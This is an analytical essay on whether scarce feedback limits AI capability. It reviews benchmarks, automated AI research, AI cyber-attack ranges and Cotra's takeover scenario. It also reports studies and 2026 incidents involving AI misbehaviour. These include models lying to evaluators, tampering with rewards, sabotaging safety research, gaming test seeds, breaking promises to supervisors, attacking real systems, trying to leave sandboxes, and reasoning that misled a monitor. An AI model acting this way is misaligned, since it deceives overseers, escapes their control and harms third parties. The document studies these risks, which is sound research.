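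Research on expertise supports this reply. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reviews psychologist James Shanteau's comparison of professions. Weather forecasters, test pilots, accountants and chess masters become skilled, while parole officers, intelligence analysts, stockbrokers and people who select staff generally don't, even with long experience. A weather forecaster faces the same kind of problem every day and soon learns whether the forecast was right, whereas an intelligence analyst deals with a different situation each time and may never find out whether the analysis was right.

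The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about how far to trust experts, jointly reached a similar conclusion, that trustworthy intuition requires a field with stable regularities, long practice, and fast, clear feedback. Founding a company only partly meets these conditions. For example, it includes selecting staff, which is on the list of things that people do badly even after years of practice.

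So people need feedback too. Where feedback is poor, human experts perform poorly, and a few founders succeed partly because so many people try. This lowers the standard that an AI system would have to beat, but in some fields a system might beat people and still not do well. The same review cites Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein's explanation that such events are too complex for anyone to predict.

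People had more room to improve over shorter periods than this suggests. In Tetlock's later forecasting tournament, superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted them 100 days ahead. They had no special knowledge of most of the subjects, so this is an example of a general way of thinking that transfers across subjects.

The other part of the reply is that people inherit a culture. A founder doesn't have to invent bookkeeping, contract law or the limited company, and can read about how others failed. A person raised without any of this would not found Amazon. But this point applies much more strongly to a system like AlphaZero than to a language model, which has read far more of the written culture than any founder. The model lacks the unwritten part, such as what people learn by watching a good manager handle an angry customer.

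The human example proves that a learner can do well in new fields with little feedback from them, but not that RL on the tasks now available would produce such a learner. Evolution needed hundreds of millions of years and vast numbers of animals. Developers have the advantage of starting from a pretrained model, but experiments so far show transfer between related kinds of computer work, or quick learning in small simulated worlds. These results are steps towards the human ability but still far from it.

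### Paid freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how far such abilities have come outside controlled experiments, across a broad range of real work. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed in 23 categories, including architecture, game development, product design, video production and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some had taken more than 100 hours. An agent gets the client's instructions and files and must deliver the finished work. Three human evaluators compare the result with the professional's. The agent succeeds if most of them think that its work meets the instructions at least as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

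In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded at 2.5% of the projects, or six of 240. Evaluators judged 46% of the agents' deliverables to be of poor quality and 36% to be incomplete. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists its score as 41.3%, or 99 projects. The previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

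This is very fast progress on work that people had paid for, across fields that have little in common except that the work is done on a computer. AI agents did not stay confined to coding and mathematics, even though the 2025 result could have been taken as proof that they would. The score is also some evidence against Ord's expectation that gains would become narrower.

It doesn't refute his hypothesis, however, because Anthropic doesn't say which tasks it trained the model on. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private, so a model can't memorise the answers. But a company could collect thousands of similar projects, pay people or use an AI judge to score them, and train on those. The model would then be good at freelance design because it had trained on it, as AlphaZero did on chess. Better pretraining or better vision could also explain part of the gain. Many of the failures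 in 2025 happened because agents couldn't check what they had made, especially in visual work such as architecture and games. Between Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the score on a test of reading charts rose from 44.8% to 73.4%.

To measure transfer, a developer would have to leave some categories of work out of training and publish results for each category, as Yao and colleagues did on a small scale. The overall score doesn't distinguish the categories a model practiced from those it didn't.

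The index also leaves out the work that matters most to the sceptic. Every project comes with written instructions and all the files an agent needs, so the agent doesn't have to decide what is worth doing. Mazeika and colleagues excluded jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and work that takes time to evaluate, such as improving a website's position in search results, where a freelancer must wait to see how search engines and competitors respond. An agent could complete all 240 projects without having to find out whether a plan had worked.

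## Would automated AI research remove the need for feedback from the world?

Developers would not need thousands of scored firms if they had a system that could learn to run one from very little experience. Nobody knows how to build such a system, but that is a problem for AI research, where feedback is much better than in business. A researcher who changes a training method can often see within hours or days whether the model does better on a test. Many people therefore expect AI companies to first train systems that excel at AI research, then have those systems solve the remaining problems.

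### The proposed route

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* describes a basic loop in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which can then do more of the research. When the loop needs no people, it is often called *recursive self-improvement*. Reaching superintelligence this way requires four things to happen, and each depends on an assumption.

1. Agents learn to do AI research from its quick, measurable feedback. This assumes that skill at the measurable parts carries over to the rest, such as deciding which problems are worth solving.
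2. The agents improve AI much faster than people could. This assumes that a shortage of computing power for experiments doesn't hold them back too much.
3. They find a way of learning that needs far less data. This assumes that one exists and that they can recognise it.
4. A system that learns this way masters other fields from existing records and a little experience. This assumes that the records and experience contain enough for even an excellent learner.

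If all of this happens, the sceptic's first premise is false, because a system will no longer need a great many scored examples of each activity.

Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, names several people who expect automated AI research to lead to broader abilities. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicts that fully automating coding will lead within a year to systems "vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task". Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, imagines data centres of automated researchers improving their algorithms until they can solve robotics and drone warfare. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects progress in AI research to make other abilities much easier to acquire, and thinks AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into a decade.

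### Reed's objection

Reed doesn't think that automating AI research will quickly produce a superintelligence. He argues that AI systems get good at what they have a chance to practise, which is why their abilities are so uneven. For example, a model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still be far from able to work as a lawyer. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for RL. The company says each environment takes one engineer a week to build and corrects a single failure that someone noticed in a leading model.

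For most activities, AI companies lack the data their models would need for practice. The internet is full of advice about raising money from investors, but it has few records of the steps people took to do it. Programming is the main exception, since the code people left online is the work itself. Reed compares training on what the internet has about other activities to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He asks how good AI would be at coding if the internet had never existed, and guesses that reaching its current ability would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks we are in that position with most other tasks. Even a system that learns from a thousandth as much data can't learn a task if the relevant data doesn't exist.

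Reed gives two reasons why simulation can't replace feedback from the world. First, researchers with no access to the real activity couldn't tell whether they were improving at a skill. Even in programming, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a common test. Second, some data doesn't exist until customers or competitors have reacted to something, so no simulator can contain it.

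An isolated system would therefore keep improving on its own tests without improving at what the tests are supposed to measure. Reed calls this a "Goodhart Singularity", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Reed also considers the reply that automated researchers don't have to master every field in advance, but only have to invent a system that learns extremely quickly once it is in the real world. He doubts that they could. He argues that to judge which of two learning algorithms is better, they would need a varied set of real problems to test them on, as evolution had.

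Reed doesn't rule out superintelligence, but he expects it to depend on slow and expensive use of AI throughout the economy, or on AI companies rebuilding parts of the economy themselves. A company could, for example, build factories and pay the workers to wear cameras.

### Practice, data and simulation

Evidence that RL generalises well has grown since May 2026, when Reed wrote that he had seen none that was compelling. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, for example, RL on two fields of command-line work also improved performance in six others. Correcting failures one at a time also becomes less of an obstacle if agents can build the training environments. At a week each, 10,000 environments would take one engineer about 200 years, but 10,000 equally good agents could finish them in a week. Building environments this way only helps with tasks for which somebody can define success.

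The claim that the relevant data doesn't exist is partly right. The Gemini model behind SIMA 2 had trained on a lot of text about games but played badly until it trained on game actions. It could then do many tasks even in Minecraft, which it had not trained on. So it needed practice at playing games, but not at Minecraft itself. Whether data is relevant also depends on the learner, and a better one might learn much more from company histories and court files than present models do.

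However, no learner can get more information from data than the data contains. When two business plans have similar success rates, whether one firm succeeds or fails over a year provides almost no information about which plan is better. To learn more, even a brilliant algorithm would have to use everything else that happened that year, which agents in an isolated data centre wouldn't see.

Reed's point about simulation also holds in a weaker form. Sony's table-tennis robot could learn in an imperfect simulator, but Sony used results from real matches to improve the simulator.

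### Can researchers recognise a better way to learn?

The most important part of Reed's argument is his claim about learning algorithms, since a much better algorithm could get around many of his other objections. If he means that researchers need problems from a field to recognise an algorithm that will work there, GRPO is a counterexample. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in its work on mathematics, and other teams then used it to train a travel agent and a forecaster of world events. DeepSeek didn't need to test the method on travel or forecasting to find out that it was useful.

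But GRPO still needed a score in each new field. An algorithm for running firms would have to learn from results that are few, late and noisy, and its success on ordinary mathematics problems wouldn't show that it can do this.

Researchers could imitate scarce, noisy and delayed feedback in fields where they already have plenty of data. Suppose they have complete records of actions and results in 40 fields. They develop learning algorithms on 30 of them and set aside the other ten for testing. In each test field, the learner sees only 20 results, with noise and long delays added, and the researchers use the complete records to measure how much it has learned. An algorithm that did best in all ten test fields would probably learn well in many others too.

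It remains uncertain whether an algorithm that learns well in the 40 test fields would also learn well in fields unlike any of them. Every field in the test has good records, and records don't react to what the learner does, whereas a competitor would. Researchers could add games in which AI agents adapt to each other, but an algorithm might then become good at learning about AI agents and not about people. The evidence so far on transfer to different kinds of tasks is not encouraging. A small model that Chen and colleagues trained to learn from experience in the Frozen Lake game still did no better on later computer tasks than on earlier ones.

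Evolution is a more hopeful example than Reed suggests, since the human brain shows that a learning algorithm can work far outside the conditions that selected it. But our ancestors had to deal with people who bargained, lied and formed alliances, as a founder does, and mathematics and coding tests mostly leave those problems out.

Isolated researchers could probably recognise an algorithm that was better at learning in general, but they couldn't be confident that it would work in markets or politics until they tried it there. Trying it would not necessarily take long. A few weeks of real sales would be a good test of whether an agent could learn within a week how customers behave, though they would provide little evidence of how well it could plan ten years ahead.

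In addition, AI companies' agents already work for paying customers, who could provide both the real problems and the observations. Reed's argument is therefore strongest against the idea that a superintelligence could emerge suddenly from an isolated data centre. It is much weaker if a company combines automated research with wide use of its products, which is closer to what Reed himself expects.

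### How much research can agents do already?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human intervention, and sorts the tasks by how long they would take a person. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), estimated success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

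OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so these numbers don't necessarily mean that the agents' skill doubled. Suppose the agents succeeded at 79% of easy tasks and 25% of hard ones. If easy tasks grew from 10% to 39% of the total, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 46% even though the agents hadn't improved.

The estimates also cover only tasks that a researcher has chosen to delegate. In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. It was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

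Agents also appear to have begun contributing ideas. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes interviews in which OpenAI researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

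### A test of choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models design experiments and interpret the results. The benchmark has eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting data for pretraining. The model being tested plays the Researcher, which describes experiments in words. A separate agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Every Researcher works with the same Coder, so programming skill should make little difference to the comparison.

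Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best human attempt. If the best expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model would be twice as efficient with experimental compute. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A model's attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

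Models' efficiency at reaching a good result has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, relative to the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months and has not accelerated in the same way.

None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a structural component absent from the research literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. By this measure, the models were no less inventive than the experts on these tasks, but the test doesn't show that models can discover a new way of learning.

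Every task also had a quick, reliable score. In versions of four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score and how it was calculated. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had been able to see the score. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The model usually built its own test set, often from public data that matched its guess about the hidden test. Agents can therefore make some progress without the official score, which is relevant to Reed's objection. But they may progress more slowly, and public data for a test of running a country would be harder to find.

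Jaffe and Sherburn also put their result into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the group behind *AI 2027*. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that the parts of research judgement they didn't measure, including the choice of problem, improve just as quickly.

They got a similar result from an economic model of self-improvement. If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, progress sustains itself under most of the estimates they used. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only under the more favourable estimates, and under none of them once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. The few parts of research that agents can't do may therefore matter a great deal.

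### Choosing problems and inventing methods

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human. Guessing would give 50%, and the test used only 92 pairs, so the model's advantage over guessing could partly be luck.

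*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the most direct test of whether agents can discover better ways to learn. Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 processor-hours each to invent a training method, then compared the results with a human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The human method came from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and seems to have copied older techniques.

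Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made their methods look better. Fable 5 described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This is a small example of what Reed predicts, in a field with unusually good feedback. People could catch it here by checking the work. The experiment measured the agents against only one human discovery, so it can't show how well they would find others.

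*Shadow evaluations* give an agent more freedom by having it work on the central question of an unpublished paper, whose authors then grade the result. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* says that most earlier evaluations covered only narrow tasks with easily verifiable results. In two trials, a system based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of compute to study how to control a chatbot's personality and how to detect faults in a type of neural network. It ran hundreds of experiments and handled the engineering well, but the papers' authors graded its results 2 and 1 out of 6, according to 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report from *Nature*'s publisher. The system settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't backtrack when its method failed, and left much of its time and compute unused.

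Two trials are too few to generalise from, and newer models have come out since. But the results are consistent with the difference between OpenAI's success rates and its researchers' complaints about judgement. Agents are already very useful when someone has defined the problem for them, but noticeably weaker when they have to find the problem themselves.

OpenAI's figures and TasteVal also don't show whether progress in AI research leads to abilities in other fields. OpenAI measures whether agents complete research tasks, and TasteVal measures how efficiently they improve a score on a machine-learning problem. Neither tests whether the resulting methods help a model learn a subject with little feedback. The recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining doesn't show this either. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) puts the new rate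 at about seven times the earlier one, but OpenAI measured it on text from its own codebase, so the trend may differ for other subjects.

A developer could test whether automated AI research reduces the need for feedback from the world by letting agents design a learning method using only mathematics and code, then applying that method, unchanged, to an unrelated field such as negotiation. If an agent trained with it learned to negotiate from far fewer conversations than the best existing method requires, that would be strong evidence against Reed's claim.

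### Humans and AI improving together

AI companies can speed up research without removing people from it. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), who work at Meta, argue for building AI that does research with people, which they call *co-improvement*. Humans and AI would choose problems, create benchmarks, design experiments and analyse failures together, and each would become more capable in the process. Developers would train and test models on these skills directly, as they now do with coding.

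Weston and Foerster expect this to be faster than full automation because people and AI are currently good at different things. They also think it would be safer, since people could steer the research at every stage. Their paper doesn't compare the two approaches experimentally, but evidence from 2026 supports the argument about speed for now. Agents can run hundreds of experiments in a few days, but people are better at noticing when the experiments address the wrong question. This advantage may not last, because if agents learn to choose problems well, waiting for people will slow them down, and a company racing its competitors will be tempted to let the agents proceed without human input.

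Co-improvement alone doesn't supply the feedback that the sceptic thinks is missing. A machine-learning researcher can tell an agent that its experiment is badly designed, but usually doesn't know whether its plan for a hospital would work. Weston and Foerster suggest that the collaboration could later extend to other sciences and to problems in society. Doctors, managers and negotiators could then correct an agent's plans, try them and report the results. This would add knowledge that no data centre contains, but only as fast as people could carry out the plans.

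## Which training process could produce a threatening system?

To threaten people, a system must be able to do great harm and be inclined to act in ways that cause it. The inclination doesn't require any wish to hurt people. A person can also supply it, for example by ordering the system to attack a hospital's computers.

To produce a threatening system without a human attacker, a training process has to supply both the ability to do harm and the inclination. The sceptic doubts that it can supply the ability, arguing that feedback is too scarce for a system to become good at planning in the open world. But a harmful inclination can arise by accident whenever the reward favours behaviour that the designers didn't want.

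### Skill in one field can be enough

A system that was good only at breaking into computers could do enormous damage. This skill suits RL almost as well as programming does, because a program can check whether an attack on a test network worked, and developers can reset the network and try again.

The UK AI Security Institute measures this skill with *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for an agent to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that it would take people 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. If the steps were independent, a model that got each one right about 96% of the time would finish 30% of its attempts, and a model that got each one right 99.5% of the time would finish 85%.

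That network was small and weakly defended. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder one with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had reported Mythos Preview's result only eight months earlier. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The models had their safeguards switched off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, so a real attack on a defended company would be harder.

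OpenAI uses the label "Critical" for models that can, among other things, carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, it said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this level. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the AI Security Institute sees such skills as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy rather than something developers train for explicitly. We would expect this if RL transfers well between kinds of computer work.

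These results make the sceptic's argument much less reassuring. Even if it is right about business and politics, models could still acquire a dangerous skill, because attacks on computers give them the feedback that those fields lack. But the cyber ranges provide no evidence that a model could take control of a country and keep it, which would also require allies, secrecy and years of adapting to opponents.

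### Cotra's scenario

Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* is the best-known detailed account of how ordinary training could give a system both the ability and the inclination to cause harm. It examines *human feedback on diverse tasks*, her term for RL on a very wide range of work with human judgement as an essential part of the reward. In her scenario, a company called Magma uses this method to train a model called Alex to do any research that a scientist could do at a computer.

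Alex first learns to predict what comes next in text, video and other data. It then learns to imitate what people do at a computer, so that its actions make at least rough sense. After that, Magma trains it with RL on mathematics, games, programming, answering questions and much else. When Alex gives business advice, its reward depends on how promising the ideas sound to human evaluators and on how well they work when people try them.

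Cotra makes three assumptions:

1. AI companies race to build the most powerful models they can, without stopping before those models could defeat humanity.
2. This kind of training keeps working with larger models and harder tasks, until the models can advance science by themselves.
3. The companies correct everyday misbehaviour but take only basic precautions against a takeover.

If all three assumptions hold, she thinks a takeover is more likely than not. She doesn't claim that they do hold, and she explicitly leaves the second undefended, which is the one the sceptic rejects. Her essay therefore describes what might happen if the argument from missing feedback is wrong, but doesn't answer that argument.

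Alex's inclination comes from the errors of its evaluators. A model that can do AI research will know how companies train models and a great deal about human psychology. Cotra calls this *situational awareness*. When the evaluators believe something false, such a model can get more reward by repeating it than by correcting them. Her example is a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s, which would have gotten more reward by keeping quiet if it discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun. Alex could also neglect whatever its evaluators don't check. Cotra calls the resulting strategy *playing the training game*. The model does whatever looks best to its evaluators, including looking safe, and knowingly ignores what they intended when that gets more reward.

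Magma can punish the lies it catches, but this may only train the model to lie more selectively. Suppose a lie gains one point if nobody notices and loses 20 points if somebody does. Lying then raises the model's expected score whenever the chance of detection is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. A model that can't estimate this chance might score highest by always being honest, but one that can would score highest by lying only when the chance is below that threshold.

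In Cotra's scenario, Magma eventually releases hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex. The copies do research so quickly that people can no longer follow it and have to base rewards on crude signs such as rising profits. While people were in control, Alex got the most reward by largely giving them what they wanted. Once the copies are powerful enough to win a conflict, they can get more by seizing whatever determines their rewards and defending it. Cotra argues that most other goals would also lead to a takeover, because people who can retrain or shut down a system are an obstacle to nearly anything it might pursue. If Magma catches a failed attempt and punishes it, Alex may learn to wait for a better opportunity.

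This last part of the scenario requires both skills and inclination to transfer from training to a takeover. Magma can't let Alex practise a real takeover, so Alex would have to plan one using skills from other tasks. Cotra expects the variety of training to make this possible, but the transfer measured so far is mostly between related kinds of computer work. As for inclination, Cotra describes training that rewards Alex only for what happens before the end of each episode, whereas a takeover would serve a goal that lasts much longer. She replies that many lasting goals would lead a clever model to play the training game, so training gives no particular reason to expect the harmless ones. Her argument is a good reason not to trust a model merely because it behaves well in the laboratory, but it doesn't establish that a model will have a lasting goal at all.

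### Would the training work at all?

One machine-learning researcher who replied to Cotra's essay put the probability that her method would automate science at "approximately 0". The researcher thought that judging scientific ideas and coming up with new ones required roughly human-level general intelligence. People struggle to give good feedback on such work, rewards are sparse, and episodes can be extremely long. At the time, RL from human feedback had worked well only in constrained settings with short episodes and frequent, accurate rewards. This is the same argument the sceptic makes about business.

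Other readers doubted that anyone could be so sure. One pointed out that in fields such as mathematics, checking an answer is much easier than finding it, so long episodes and poor evaluation need not be a problem there. Another said that someone could have made a similar argument against language models five years earlier, when the transformer, the type of network behind them, was new. The researcher answered that this objection would count equally against every claim that AI needs a breakthrough.

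An estimate of about zero now looks much too confident. Agents already complete many of the research tasks that OpenAI's staff give them, and the best models choose experiments efficiently when they have a reliable score. But the researcher was right that judging ideas and working on open-ended questions would be the hard parts. Much of the progress came from rewards that a program can compute, which supports the reply about mathematics more than it supports a method that relies on human judgement of long projects.

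So the evidence for Cotra's second assumption has become stronger for tasks with checkable results, but it does not confirm the assumption for science as a whole, and it is even weaker for politics.

### Agents that learn from consequences

Steven Byrnes, who criticised the rewards that Silver and Sutton propose for the "era of experience", also argues that language models pick up human manners directly in pretraining, because they learn to write what people would write. He therefore takes the apparent niceness of today's chatbots as some evidence that they really are nice. An agent that learned almost everything from RL would not pick up manners this way. It could learn to predict what people feel, as a hunter predicts what an animal will do, without learning to care about them. Byrnes expects such an agent to cooperate only while cooperation earns reward, unless somebody designs a reward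 that makes it value kindness for its own sake.

Developers usually deal with bad behaviour by changing the reward or the training environment and trying again. Byrnes thinks this will keep working for a while, producing better and better products, and then fail rather suddenly. A sufficiently good planner would treat the developers' correction as an obstacle and hide the behaviour they would correct. Limiting the reward to what happens in the next hour might prevent this, but it would remove the long-term planning that makes these agents attractive. He thinks a safe reward probably exists, because some very capable people are also kind, but says nobody knows how to write one.

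Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a capable enough long-term planner would probably interfere with its reward. They imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. From past rewards, the agent can't tell whether reward depends on the number on the box or on the number the camera sees. It can easily find out by holding a piece of paper with a higher number in front of the camera. If this increases its reward, the agent can get the most reward by controlling the camera and preventing people from ever taking it back.

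Byrnes gives a reason to doubt one step of this argument, although he is no less worried about the outcome. Many people who understand exactly how an addictive drug works still refuse to try it, because they judge the plan by what they value now, not by how rewarding the drug would feel. Similarly, an agent that had learned to value having a button pressed might not want to bypass the button by rewiring it, and so might never run Cohen and colleagues' experiment. It could still take the button by force. The agent interferes differently in the two arguments, but in both it has a reason to remove people's control.

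Neither argument gives much evidence about how close present models are to such an agent. Today's models get much of their behaviour from pretraining, and most of their training episodes end within hours. Researchers can measure whether RL is already making them pursue reward.

### Do models learn to serve the grader?

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested the central step in Cotra's scenario. The team, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, the *grader*, meaning whatever scores the model's work, rewarded a certain programming style, while OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite style. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and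 calculated

$$\text{grader gap} = p_1 - p_2.$$

Here $p_1$ is how often the first copy uses the style its grader rewards rather than the opposite style, and $p_2$ is how often the second copy uses that same style, which its own grader doesn't reward. If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The gap is negative if the model follows the developer rather than the grader.

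The team applied this to several versions of a model from an OpenAI o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow between the early and late versions, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed small. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. The late version's choice to keep or break the promise depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early version's did.

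To check the method, the team measured the gap for a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward hack. The gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This makes it more likely that the method measures what it is supposed to.

The experiment is good evidence for Cotra's claim that RL pushes models towards playing the training game. But it comes from one training run, and the company adds safety training before releasing a model. A model that writes programs to score well with a grader may also have no goals for what happens after grading.

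### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

A reward hack may also change how a model behaves in unrelated situations. An early controlled study at Anthropic examined how a model that exploits simple flaws in its tasks could go on to tamper with the reward itself, the behaviour that Cohen and colleagues predict.

In a larger study, *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), Anthropic researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then applied RL on tasks where the cheating worked. The model learned to cheat routinely. It also began to pretend to be aligned, sabotage safety research, disrupt monitoring, cooperate with hackers and frame colleagues, though it didn't need to do any of this to pass the programming tests.

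This supports the claim that training on a flawed reward can produce a broad harmful inclination, even if nobody rewards the broader behaviour. But the researchers found that they could mostly prevent the wider misbehaviour by describing cheating as acceptable in the training instructions, although the model still learned to cheat. The reward was the same in both cases, but the instructions changed what cheating meant, and a model can only have learned such meanings from human text. Pretraining can therefore spread bad habits as well as good ones, and arguments that consider only the reward overlook its influence.

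*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud while acting as agents in test scenarios. These scenarios are artificial, and a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. The incidents of 2026 are more informative because the models attacked real systems.

### The incidents of 2026

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), also by Anthropic, added a fourth incident and examined why the models had gained access. In each case, the model was supposed to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a simulated target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a setup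 error had connected it to the internet. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

Anthropic first thought that the models had mistaken real targets for simulated ones, since some of their reasoning described the targets as simulated. For a later assessment, researchers replayed the run of Claude Mythos 5 with clearer evidence that it was on the real internet. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and calls this *biased reasoning*.

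The incidents support the claim that a model can take harmful actions for hours without anyone directing it to attack those particular victims. They also show that a model can do harm without an ambitious goal, because all the models were trying to finish the exercise they had been given. But Anthropic found no goals beyond the task, no coordination between models and no attempts to hide what they had done, which counts against reading the incidents as an early form of Cotra's takeover. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

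The researchers then built simulations of similar situations to compare models. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that the agent is not supposed to leave. Anthropic scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox | Average score for biased reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | about 4.6 |
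| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | about 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | about 1.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | about 1.6 |

The first column probably overstates how often this would happen in normal use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The two newest models took severely harmful actions only after correctly concluding that the environment was simulated. Still, Mythos 5.1 is more capable than Mythos 5 and behaved much better, so more ability doesn't automatically bring a worse inclination.

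Anthropic suspects that reward hacking caused much of the difference between models. It tested this by simulating another attack, similar to an earlier incident involving OpenAI's models. None of Anthropic's production models attacked the simulated victim. The company also deliberately trained a variant of Opus 4.8 to reward hack, and this variant attacked the victim in 38% of runs.

One finding about monitoring is especially relevant to Cotra's scenario, in which people lose track of what their models are doing. An AI monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning flagged only about 1% of the model's actions during the incident, because the reasoning persuaded the monitor that everything was simulated. When the researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. Reasoning that excuses a harmful action can mislead an overseer even if the model isn't trying to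 deceive anyone.

### Training that carries over in the other direction

If bad habits generalise, good ones might too. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5. It trained the first partly on early *alignment environments*, such as impossible tasks that reward the model only for accepting failure, and trained the second without them. The second did slightly worse in safety tests, but employees found it much more usable, and the company chose it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the alignment environments a mistake.

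This is a small real example of Cotra's third assumption. A company that cares about safety accepted a slightly worse test result because the product was better, and the tests did not show how serious the problem was. The company's later experiment is more encouraging. Researchers trained another copy from the same point midway through RL, using a wider range of alignment environments. Its average score for biased reasoning on scenarios outside its training fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5.

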